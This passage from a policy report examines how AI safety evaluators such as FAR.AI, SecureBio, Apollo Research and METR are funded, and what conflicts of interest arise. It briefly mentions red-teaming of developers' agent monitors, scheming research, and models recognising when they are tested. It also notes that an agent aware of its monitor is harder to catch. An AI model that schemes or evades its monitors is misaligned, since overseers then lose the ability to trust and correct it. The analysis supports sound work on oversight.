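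However, METR gets similar access without charging, so the value of access is a reason to work with developers but not in itself to take their money. Fees matter most to a charity that could not otherwise afford the work.

Banning every financial tie could also exclude people the field needs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that few people have the relevant expertise, which makes it particularly important to disclose and manage conflicts of interest in proportion to their seriousness.

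### FAR.AI's rules

FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates "where practical", so it can make exceptions. Its policy mentions free work only for governments, standards bodies and nonprofits with similar aims, and only when the work clearly supports its mission and staff have time.

The 10% cap applies to all revenue from for-profit AI developers, so it appears to cover their gifts as well as their fees. It also covers money from charities acting on a developer's behalf, so a company cannot avoid the limit by paying through its own foundation. It does not appear to cover personal gifts from a developer's employees, which METR refuses.

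FAR.AI's leaders must approve every engagement and decide whether it fits the mission. That should stop a researcher from agreeing to an unsuitable contract, but the same leaders are responsible for the budget. The published policy does not require approval from the board or anyone outside the charity.

FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its rights. It also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, and to state in its publications whether paid work informed the research.

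FAR.AI enforces all these rules itself. Its published policy sets no penalty for exceeding the cap and does not provide for an outside check.

### What a 10% cap allows

FAR.AI's revenue in 2024 was $24.3 million, so the cap would have allowed it to take up to $2.43 million from developers. It spent $8.6 million that year, according to Longterm Wiki, so developers could have covered about 28% of its costs under the cap. Its service income from all clients was far below the cap.

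The limit also changes from year to year. Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, a summary of the charity's tax data, gives revenue of $8.1 million for 2023, so the limit that year would have been a tenth of that, or $810,000. It would have tripled in 2024 because donors gave more, although developers had become no less risky.

One gift can cause much of such a rise. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists a $14,420,253 grant from National Philanthropic Trust to FAR.AI under the year 2025. A gift of that size raises the cap by $1.44 million in the year the charity records it. The listing doesn't show whether FAR.AI recorded the grant in 2024. If it did, its cap without the gift would have been just under $1 million, about 11% of its spending.

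National Philanthropic Trust manages donor-advised funds, accounts whose holders recommend grants to charities. Public filings name the trust but not the account holder. Nothing suggests that a developer's employee recommended this grant, but an outsider could not have checked, so compliance with a cap that counted employees' gifts would be hard to verify.

The cap could rise further, because FAR.AI has announced more than $30 million from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). That would permit about $3 million of developer income, spread over the years in which FAR.AI records the gifts, though some of the gifts may already be in the figures above.

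Money that a charity passes on to others also raises the limit. FAR.AI gave $1.46 million in grants to other researchers in 2024, according to its return on Siviq. If donors supplied that money in the same year, it raised the limit by $146,000 without paying for any of FAR.AI's own work. Government contracts could have the same effect. FAR.AI leads the EU consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* names two other members and three subcontractors. If FAR.AI records the whole payment as revenue before paying the others, their shares will increase the amount it can take from developers.

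A cap measured against spending would avoid some of these problems. The table compares the two kinds of cap. It includes Redwood Research, which covered its 2024 spending mainly from earlier donations, only as an illustration.

| | FAR.AI, 2023 | FAR.AI, 2024 | Redwood Research, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $8.1 million | $24.3 million | $22,060 |
| Spending | $2.8 million | $8.6 million | $2.9 million |
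| 10% of revenue | $810,000 | $2.43 million | $2,206 |
| 10% of spending | $280,000 | $860,000 | $290,000 |

Spending is a better measure of dependence than revenue because it shows how many salaries a charity would have to fund from other sources if its clients left. A revenue cap would have barred Redwood from almost any paid work in 2024, even though a $100,000 contract would have covered less than 4% of its costs. For FAR.AI, the revenue cap would have allowed almost three times as much client income as the spending cap in both years.

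FAR.AI's revenue in 2024 far exceeded its costs, so it could fairly argue that losing even $2.43 million would not have forced it to lay anyone off. But donors had restricted much of that revenue to particular purposes or later years, so FAR.AI might not have been able to use it to replace income from a lost client. A cap based on average spending over three years would be steadier than either version in the table.

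Neither version limits how much comes from a single company. One developer could have supplied the whole $2.43 million, or ten could have supplied $243,000 each. Either way, the total might make a charity reluctant to criticize the industry, but one company could threaten to withdraw all of it only in the first case. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

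A cap on the share of revenue from each client would address this. If FAR.AI had limited each developer to 2.5% of its revenue in 2024, no developer could have paid it more than about $607,000, and it would have needed at least four developers as clients to get 10% of its revenue from them. The right percentage is a matter of judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, which could help outsiders judge how much an auditor depends on one client.

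Strict caps are hardest on small charities, because a single contract can exceed them. Palisade Research earned 10.7% of its income from services in 2024. If one developer had bought all those services, Palisade would have broken FAR.AI's rule with a contract worth less than $350,000. A new charity might reasonably start with a higher cap and lower it as its donations grow.

### What clients can still keep private

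The right to publish is limited. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements and give clients ownership of the work it does for them, so it often cannot discuss what it found when testing pre-release models. The public may never see some of the findings that would help most in judging whether a developer released a model too early.

FAR.AI says it will withhold findings to prevent clear safety harms, for instance until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a particular company from competitive harm. A confidentiality clause can undermine this policy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with information developers consider crucial intellectual property. If a contract defines such information as confidential, FAR.AI would have to withhold it even when publication would harm only the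 client's business.

Giving a developer ownership of the work can also limit how an organization uses it later. Suppose FAR.AI writes a new test for one developer's model, and the developer owns the test. FAR.AI might then need permission to run it on a rival's model or share it with a government, and might have to write another from scratch. Donors would lose some of the benefit they could expect from a charity's expertise, although the developer would at least have paid for the work.

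FAR.AI says in its policy that it will never sign an agreement that would jeopardize its ability to comment freely on public models. If it found a weakness before release and the client didn't fix it, FAR.AI could test the public version and publish what it found there, as long as it didn't reveal what it had learned in confidence.

This protection comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and does not help with models that a company uses only internally. For those cases, FAR.AI says it "may engage appropriate oversight bodies when warranted". It does not name the bodies or say what would warrant contacting them, so a researcher who found a serious problem would have little guidance.

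Freedom to comment matters to FAR.AI because it also publishes evaluations and rankings of models' safety. Readers would want to know if a ranked developer was a paying client. FAR.AI promises to disclose paid work that informed its research, but that promise might not cover a ranking based only on public tests, even if FAR.AI was advising one of the ranked companies on another project. A list of current clients would tell readers about such relationships. Epoch AI already names organizations it has worked with, so at least some developers do not insist on secrecy.

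Consulting can also lead a charity to judge its own advice. If FAR.AI recommends a safeguard and later tests it, a poor result would embarrass FAR.AI as well as the client. FAR.AI leaves implementation decisions to its clients, which reduces its responsibility for the outcome, but it still has an interest in having been right. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. FAR.AI's policy does not separate advising from evaluating in this way.

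### Rules at other organizations

SecureBio accepts developers' money but has published no cap on that revenue. Its main safeguards apply to each assessment. It refuses funding that depends on results and does not let developers control its research. Developers can require it to remove confidential business information, but not poor results. If SecureBio removes something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

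SecureBio also keeps more control of its tests than FAR.AI promises to. It holds back a private set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on the private and shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any of its tests, and reports only summary scores so that developers cannot work on individual questions.

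SecureBio charges only for its costs, so it has less to gain from pleasing a client than it would at a market rate. But this also leaves no surplus for other research, and if the price covers only the cost of running the tests, donors must still pay for the years of work that went into building them.

A cap might nevertheless be useful to SecureBio. It has announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation for its work detecting disease outbreaks. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, and the two have almost identical boards, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it acts on the company's behalf. If it does, SecureBio would need about $155 million from other sources over the life of the grant to stay within FAR.AI's 10% limit. SecureBio's AI division has its own leadership and budget, which offer some protection that a cap on the whole organization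 would not account for.

Epoch AI says it relies mostly on grants and donations, but that statement does not commit it to a ceiling on income from paid work. Apollo Research's norms, published while it was still a sponsored project, ban payment that depends on results and keep staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. FAR.AI's published consulting policy includes neither rule.

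FAR.AI's cap limits how much a charity could lose by offending developers, while SecureBio's rules make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. SecureBio's rules are more useful to someone reading a particular report, because even a small client can suppress a finding if the contract allows it. FAR.AI could adopt most of these rules and keep its cap, although it might lose clients who want their results kept private.

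## The case for running evaluation as a business

FAR.AI's cap works only if donors supply most of its budget. Some evaluators doubt that donors can keep up as companies build and use more AI, so they want customers to pay for the work and investors to pay for expansion. Apollo Research is a useful test of this view because it began as a charitable project, with stated reservations about profiting from evaluation, and became a public benefit corporation in 2026.

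### How Apollo became a company

When Apollo Research launched in 2023, it said publicly that its legal form would depend on how much donors gave and on whether it found a product that made money and improved safety. It suggested auditing, red-teaming, or interpretability tools (tools for studying a model's internal workings). It also warned that trying to maximize profits from these would create "obvious perverse incentives", and said it would ideally rely entirely on philanthropic or public money.

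At the time, Apollo had eight researchers and engineers and was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget. It soon won contracts. Apollo reported that the UK AISI had hired it to develop tests for deception, and that it had red-teamed an OpenAI service for retraining models before the service launched. But in December 2024, Apollo was still looking for donors who would make recurring commitments of $1 million or more, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

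Apollo Research converted from a nonprofit on January 20, 2026. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It also said that safety research and tools lagged far behind the risks, and that it expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round (a start-up's first substantial sale of shares), with nine other investors. According to the announcement, which doesn't give the amount, investors offered more than Apollo was raising. The money is for a separate product team that builds tools to monitor AI coding agents (programs that write and run code with little supervision). Donors still pay for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

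The new company also needed intellectual property that belonged to the nonprofit. Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the company paid the nonprofit that price, so investors did not get work that donors had funded for free. By January, Apollo had not decided what to do with the nonprofit, but it planned to spend the nonprofit's remaining funds on its original mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluation.

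Apollo and Luthien, another AI safety group, have both left the nonprofit form this year. Luthien decided to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) because grant cycles moved more slowly than its market and a start-up programme it had joined required a for-profit structure. It was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts.

### Companies that began as businesses

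Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests whether attackers could misuse a model and how well the model resists attack. The abilities it tests for range from getting past antivirus software to hacking without human help. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. That is almost twice the combined 2024 income of METR, FAR.AI, Palisade and Redwood. According to CTech, an Israeli business news site, Sequoia first invested $30 million, and a second round of about $50 million followed within weeks.

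Irregular says that OpenAI and Anthropic are clients and that its revenue is "millions" a year. Even $2 million would be more than twice what the four charities earned from services in 2024.

Gray Swan, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million in May 2026. Link (2026) announced the round in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* and described three linked products. In Arena, more than 15,000 people compete to break AI models. Gray Swan uses records of their attacks to train the models behind Shade, which attacks clients' systems automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour in systems already in use. The company has more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

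The three companies publish different things. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 system cards the company contributed to and summarizes what it tested and found for each. It also lists the company's research papers. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Gray Swan's funding announcement reports that 11 recent system cards cite the company, but gives none of the findings. Both this announcement and Irregular's are mainly about the companies' clients and investors.

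Gray Swan cites its appearance in system cards as a reason for other businesses to trust it. One of its investors says in the announcement that corporate security teams now expect the same standard. Apollo's home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, includes praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. Losing a frontier developer as a client could cost companies like these more than the fee, because the relationship helps them sell to other customers, which a nonprofit evaluator doesn't have.

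### The argument from scale

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, made the fullest case for the business model in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay published alongside the conversion. He argues that some products can both make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer and earn a profit. He uses AGI to mean systems that could do safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more.

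Hobbhahn expects AI to do much more of the work of designing tests, running them and looking for failures, and thinks an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. Even the lower figure is more than METR's total spending in 2024. Donors could pay for some of this, but he believes private investors have more money for expansion and usually decide faster.

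A company that monitors thousands of its customers' agents at work also sees failures that researchers might never produce in a laboratory, and it can try many fixes. Hobbhahn compares the possible market to computer security, which he puts at 5–10% of IT spending. If a market of that size appears, he wants people who care about extreme risks to lead it, because companies without that motive may not address those risks until after a disaster.

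This case depends on what Hobbhahn calls a "load-bearing" assumption, that lessons from today's products will apply to much more capable systems. A monitor that stops an agent from leaking passwords might also help catch one that sabotages its developer, since both tasks require tracking what the agent does on a computer. But an agent that knows about the monitor and plans around it is harder to catch, and ordinary customers may never pay anyone to solve that problem. Hobbhahn accepts that theoretical research and most AI governance work belong outside companies that need to make a profit.

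METR is the main evidence against the claim that only a business can grow large enough. Its $71 million in recent commitments is close to what Irregular raised, and METR does not have to earn that money back. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements covered two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, as well as two companies, so an evaluator doesn't need to be a business to get access to a developer. However, few charities can raise money the way METR does. Apollo could not find enough large, recurring gifts in 2024, even though it was already testing models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

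The large sums at Irregular and Gray Swan also came from investors, who expect customers to provide much more later. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said the funding valued Irregular at $450 million. If investors eventually value the company at ten times its annual revenue (an assumed multiple), it will need $45 million a year in revenue just to maintain that valuation. Ten frontier developers would each have to spend $4.5 million a year with Irregular to provide that.

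That gives evaluators a strong reason to look for customers elsewhere. *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, where Madrona explains why it became one of Gray Swan's lead investors, is about the market for AI agents in ordinary businesses. Hobbhahn himself warns that a company might set out to serve developers, find them too small a market, and end up making products for other businesses that do little to reduce extreme risks. Or developers might ask it for capability tests or training tasks for their models, and pay more for those than for safety tests. LMArena's sales to developers suggest that this temptation is real.

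Hobbhahn also worries that founders would talk themselves into each such step by reasoning that more revenue can always pay for more safety work later. He is candid about these dangers, but he doesn't give outsiders a way to tell when a company has gone too far. One test would be the share of a company's staff working on risks that no customer pays it to study, which the company could publish every year.

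*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, is a harsher criticism that opposes evaluation work altogether. It argues that evaluators spend charitable and public money on free testing for developers and depend on those developers for access to models. Charging developers answers the complaint about free work, but evaluators still depend on them for access and now have income to lose as well.

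### Investors' interests

Investors want the company to become more valuable, and an unfavourable report could lower its value by losing it a major client. Apollo says it chose investors who support its mission, which may help while they own the shares. But they can sell, and later funding rounds may bring in investors who care less about safety.

Apollo's conflict-of-interest norms predate the conversion by two months. They ruled out investment from any organization that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate, so OpenAI could not have joined the seed round. They also bar work that would lead Apollo to misrepresent its results. But the published version doesn't mention investments by a developer's employees, or by investors who own shares in both a developer and Apollo.

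Such overlaps occur in related businesses. Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026) reports that the backers of White Circle, a Paris start-up that monitors companies' AI systems, include OpenAI's head of developer experience and an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic. If Apollo took money from similar investors, its recusal rule would not solve the problem, because the whole company would benefit.

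A developer could also try to buy an evaluator. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is now one of the four organizations assessing OpenAI from inside. An evaluator's shareholders could make a lot of money from such a sale, so its staff may have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer, even one that is a minor client. METR and other charities have no shareholders who could profit from a sale.

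### Selling a monitor while testing other monitors

Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, creates a conflict that Apollo's published norms do not address. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher's two parts. Watcher Live blocks a coding agent's harmful actions as they happen or steers the agent back to its task, and Watcher Analyze lets a customer study what its agents did and where they failed.

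Apollo Research has tested monitors built by Anthropic and OpenAI. It attacked Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent may take its next action, and in September 2026 it attacked the equivalent system in OpenAI's Codex. Apollo said in a recruitment post that it planned to run more such tests with several developers while improving its own monitors.

People usually worry that paid evaluators will be too lenient with clients. Apollo also has a reason to be too harsh, because a business that reads about gaps in a developer's free or built-in monitor may buy Watcher. These two motives will not reliably cancel out, and readers cannot tell which is stronger in a given report.

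Apollo also learns confidential details about systems that compete with its product. For its four-month project inside OpenAI, Apollo is being given access to monitoring systems and to records of the behaviour they flagged. Apollo's general security rule limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, which should keep much of it from the product team. But the May update says that the monitoring team's research and product groups "feed into each other", so the separation is hardest to maintain within that team, where it matters most.

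If OpenAI or Anthropic bought Watcher, Apollo would be judging its own product whenever it assessed that developer's safeguards. Its published customers are "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises", which may or may not include a frontier developer. Advice can create a similar conflict without a sale, as with FAR.AI's consulting, and Apollo is already helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found in the Codex monitor.

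Apollo mainly replies that it keeps the product arm separate from research, and that donors still support work that customers would not buy. Its recusal rule would keep an employee who owned OpenAI shares off an evaluation of OpenAI, but everyone who owns shares in Apollo benefits from Watcher's sales. A ban on selling monitoring tools to the developers Apollo evaluates would deal with the most serious case. Financial auditors face similar limits on what they may sell their clients. The ban would cost Apollo little revenue if Watcher's customers really are elsewhere.

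### What a mission seat can block

Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026, so it had room for only one mission director. He is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

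If the board decides by simple majority, Kokotajlo can't block anything that the other two directors support. He has the deciding vote only when they disagree. His influence would shrink if the board grew to five and recover somewhat with a sixth seat. Two mission directors out of six could block a proposal with one colleague's help, because a tied vote normally fails.

A veto over decisions such as selling the company to a developer or weakening the conflict-of-interest norms would protect the mission better. The announcement doesn't mention such a veto or who can appoint or remove a mission director. Apollo said it was still working on other governance measures.

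Even a veto would not prevent most of the ways a client might influence an evaluator, because boards decide on budgets, executives and mergers, and rarely see the wording of a test report. A mission director's strongest power may be to resign and explain why, which would embarrass Apollo badly if the director were as well known as Kokotajlo.

PBC status adds little protection by itself, and investors may not care much about it. In a comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, someone from the safety start-up Fulcrum Research wrote that no investor seemed to care that the company was a PBC when it raised seed money, and that they believed another start-up had the same experience.

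### Apollo since the conversion

Apollo says on its home page that Watcher now monitors trillions of tokens a month. This suggests large customers use it, but the figure measures activity rather than sales. Neither the conversion announcement nor the May update includes a revenue figure, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether customers are paying for more research than donors did.

By May 2026 the company had opened a San Francisco office with three people and hoped to have at least ten there by the end of the year. It also planned a Washington office for policy work, which is unlikely to make a profit.

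Evaluations became Apollo's second research priority. Its first is now studying how scheming arises during training and whether future models will scheme by default, because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. A company seeking quick profits would probably not have chosen this priority, which is some evidence against the worry that investors would immediately push Apollo away from basic research. However, the seed money was for products, and investors may become less patient if Watcher sells badly.

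The change in priorities didn't reduce Apollo's work for developers. Apollo lists seven system cards for 2025 and six for the first seven months of 2026. In one of the six, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it declined to give any formal assessment, two weeks after announcing the conversion. In another, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of recognizing that it was being tested of any model Apollo had seen.

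OpenAI published 12 of the 16 system cards on Apollo's list, and Apollo now has six people working inside the company. The list doesn't show what OpenAI paid for this work. But if OpenAI's share of Apollo's evaluation income is similar to its share of the system cards, Apollo depends heavily on one developer for that income, and steady sales of Watcher to other businesses would make it easier for Apollo to stop working with OpenAI.

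## The case for government clients

A government that hires an evaluator usually has no AI model to sell, so it has no sales to lose if the evaluator finds a model dangerous. Public clients let an organization earn money from its expertise without depending on the companies it judges. METR, for example, refuses developers' money but has a contract with the European AI Office. The AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that outside evaluations are often more legitimate because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, and that state-backed evaluators can also use national security expertise.

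A public client may also be able to act on a bad result. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself, and the Commission can ask developers to reduce a risk or restrict a model, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. A developer can ignore a charity's report more easily than one its regulator commissioned.

### European contracts

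The Commission sought outside help through a tender worth €9.08 million, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The tender had six lots, which bidders could win separately. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives budgets for four of the lots, which leaves €2.28 million for the other two.

| Lot | Budget | Known suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
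| Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Probably METR and Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democracy | – | Technopolis Group and collaborators |
| Software for testing AI agents | – | – |

These are budgets, and the final prices may differ. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) is the source for the contractors on the loss-of-control lot. It reports that the Commission awarded contracts to METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp, a US company that stress-tests AI, in late 2025. The records list loss of control as the subject of METR's and Epoch's contracts, which matches that lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced that it had been selected. It had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

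Each supplier's share is modest. The first lot's budget is €600,000 a year for three years, which would give each of the six organizations €100,000 a year if they shared it equally. If METR received a third of the loss-of-control budget over the same period, it would get €200,000 a year, less than half of one salary at the top of its advertised range.

Donors also subsidize some of this work, such as FAR.AI's evaluation of manipulation. Critics who object to donors subsidizing OpenAI may mind less when they subsidize a regulator, but the charity still has to raise the money.

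### British and American contracts

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes notices of its contracts. The table lists eight UK government contracts for evaluation and closely related work, and excludes grants.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Awarded | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | £5,000,000 | July 2025 | 18 bids |
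| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 | October 2024 | List of approved suppliers |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £950,000 | February 2025 | 3 bids |
| Mila | *International AI Safety Report* | £720,000 | May 2025 | Direct award |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 | December 2025 | List of approved suppliers |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | Cyber evaluation and advice | £293,151 | January 2024 | Direct award |
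| FutureHouse | Biology tests for AI with software tools | £235,084 | January 2024 | Direct award |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | October 2025 | Direct award |

The contracts total about £9.9 million, and half of that went to Rethink Priorities UK, part of a nonprofit research group. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million for the Rethink Priorities UK contract and a final total of twice that.

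Some of the money may have gone to organizations that the table doesn't name. Smarter Society ran a fund through which AISI wanted to "massively increase" its collection of tests, but the notice from DSIT (2025) does not show how much reached evaluators. The notice also appeared about six months after the contract ended, so outsiders could not have used it to track the spending as it happened.

Large firms and established institutes compete for the same budgets. The consulting firm Deloitte won the chemistry work, and DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records that Deloitte expected to subcontract only 9% of it, for laboratory studies. RAND Europe is the supplier of the infrastructure work that DSIT (2026) describes, according to *CNI Monitoring*, an entry on the procurement tracking site Stotles.

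Less is public about payments in the United States. SecureBio says it won an award from CAISI to develop biological evaluations before it joined the EU consortium. It calls both awards major contracts but gives no value for the American one.

### Winning and delivering a public contract

In a tender, a public body describes the work, sets a deadline and scores the bids. For the contract that Rethink Priorities won, quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. A small specialist with expensive researchers can win under those weights. But bidding takes time. Eighteen organizations bid for this contract, 13 of them small or medium-sized. If each spent £10,000 of staff time on its bid, the total was £180,000, of which £170,000 went into losing bids.

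A consortium lets a small organization bid for a contract it could not carry out alone. SecureBio knows biology, for example, but the EU lot also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI brings red-teaming experience, and SaferAI contributes risk modelling. Subcontractors can join for narrower tasks, although they usually depend on the lead organization to pay them.

The process can be slow. Bids for the EU tender were due on August 25, 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. FAR.AI and SecureBio announced their success more than five months later.

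A direct award is faster because the buyer chooses a supplier without inviting rival bids. The buyer has to justify the lack of competition, and DSIT (2024) stated that, for technical reasons, only FutureHouse could supply the biology tests it needed. A direct award can still involve a standstill period, a delay during which other suppliers can object. The government planned to wait eight working days before signing with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, according to Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025), a notice on the UK's procurement site.

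The type of price in a contract determines who pays for unexpected costs. Under a fixed price, the evaluator bears the extra cost if a test takes twice as long as planned. Under cost recovery, the client pays for the hours and computing the evaluator uses, often up to a ceiling. Fixed prices are risky in this field because a new model can make a half-finished test too easy. The client can also agree to pay for extra work, as DSIT apparently did with Pattern Labs. DSIT (2024) extended that contract and raised its value by half, from £195,434.

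Many contracts pay at milestones, when the client accepts a finished piece of work, so the supplier has to cover salaries until then. The EU's budget for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks averages €50,000 a month. If the Commission paid every six months and took another two months to process the invoice, the consortium would need €400,000 before it received anything. An advance payment would reduce that sum. Palisade Research apparently faced a similar wait for payment at the end of 2024.

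Security rules can exclude small organizations from work that involves classified information. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns against overstating this barrier. Much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance, because a test can measure whether a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems.

Ownership of the results may matter more. The Commission wants its contractors to develop new tests that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy protects the tests, but it probably also stops the evaluator from publishing them or selling them to another client. SecureBio avoids part of this problem by also supplying tests it had already built, such as its Virology Capabilities Test. An organization that already has its own tests can be paid to adapt them and still use them elsewhere.

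### In-house testing, contracts and grants

Governments can develop evaluations themselves instead of buying them. AISI, for example, has built what it calls one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. Thurnherr and colleagues compare in-house development with joint development by a government and its contractors, and with grants for independent development. They also consider leaving the work to AI companies, which have expertise but an obvious conflict of interest.

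In-house development gives a government the most secrecy and independence, but it is expensive and brings independent organizations no income. It can also raise their costs if the government hires the researchers they need.

Contracts bring in income, but the client decides what to buy. In the chemistry work, AISI promised "detailed guidance" on every deliverable. Such guidance makes quality easier to control but leaves the supplier little room to pursue a different question. It also takes staff time on both sides, which Thurnherr and colleagues count as a drawback.

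Grants give recipients more freedom. AISI's Challenge Fund, which DSIT (2025) classifies as a grant, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*. Applicants can propose topics outside AISI's priorities. The EU's research programme has a similar option, a call listed by Ideal-ist for new methods of evaluating general-purpose AI, partly for the AI Office's use. Thurnherr and colleagues say grants encourage experiments and let several groups check the same result, but come with weaker oversight.

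An independent organization should generally prefer a grant for research it already wants to do and a contract for work that mainly serves the government. A grant can still create a conflict of interest. For example, METR, which AISI supports, should disclose that support if it ever assesses AISI's work.

Governments can combine these approaches by doing classified work in-house and contracting out the rest. AISI has done so deliberately. In a notice seeking a business partner, DSIT (2025) said AISI wanted to stimulate the wider market for safety research by contracting partners to develop evaluations.

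### Governments have interests too

A government client can be the party under review. According to DSIT's *Justification* (2025), when AISI wanted its own risk methods assessed, DSIT chose SaferAI, a Paris-based nonprofit, without competition and paid it directly. This is an issuer-pays arrangement with a government as the issuer. The fee was small, and AISI deserves credit for inviting outside criticism, but SaferAI had the same reason to please its client that an evaluator hired by OpenAI would have.

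Governments may also want particular AI companies to succeed. The Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. If the AI Office later has to evaluate that model, its contractors will be judging a project the Commission selected. People may also suspect them of treating American models harshly to help a European rival. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria in advance and applying them to every model.

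American policy creates a similar tension. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An evaluator that wants more work from CAISI might hesitate to publish findings that support stricter European rules.

National preference can affect which evaluators win contracts as well as what they find. The EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for "top-tier AI evaluation capabilities in the EU", which could lead officials to favour European suppliers. So far the Commission has hired several American organizations, including METR and FAR.AI. The UK has also bought abroad, but the four foreign suppliers in the table received only 13% of the money. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026)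 records a £10.5 million contract with the operator of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, partly to help industry develop AI testing products. That is more than the UK has committed to all eight suppliers in the table combined.

A government client's priorities can change with little warning. AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Its earlier priorities had included psychological risks to users as well as weapons and hacking. Outside work continued after the change, with four of the eight contracts, worth £6.1 million, coming afterwards. But the largest of them covers hacking and autonomy, and another covers critical infrastructure. An organization that studies emotional dependence on chatbots could reasonably worry about its prospects.

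Secrecy is harder to judge from outside because the award notices don't include the contractors' publication rights. The Commission's private tests could reveal a serious danger that the public never hears about. Governments have better reasons for secrecy than most companies, especially when a finding could help someone build a weapon. They are also more open about money. Anyone can look up exactly what DSIT agreed to pay SaferAI, while OpenAI's fees to evaluators remain private. A safety organization could ask for the right to publish its methods and a summary of its findings after a fixed delay, with an exception for dangerous details.

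The most serious weakness is the small number of public buyers. The EU tender is worth about €3 million a year over three years, several times what the four charities with itemized tax returns earned from services in 2024. FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI, METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp now all work for the Commission, directly or indirectly. If it did not renew the work, they could all lose income at once, so they may be reluctant to criticize how it enforces the AI Act. Clients in several countries would reduce this dependence. SecureBio has had contracts on both sides of the Atlantic, and SaferAI has worked for the EU and the UK.

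Taxpayers also pay costs that developers could afford. A government could recover the money through a levy on developers and still choose the evaluators itself.

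## The case for having someone else choose and pay the evaluator

Developers now both choose their evaluator and pay it, and a levy would separate those two powers. Some people think the choice does as much damage as the payment, because even if an evaluator refuses, caps or discloses its fees, the company under review still decides who reviews it. They would rather have a third party, such as a fund or a regulator, pick the evaluator and pay it with developers' money.

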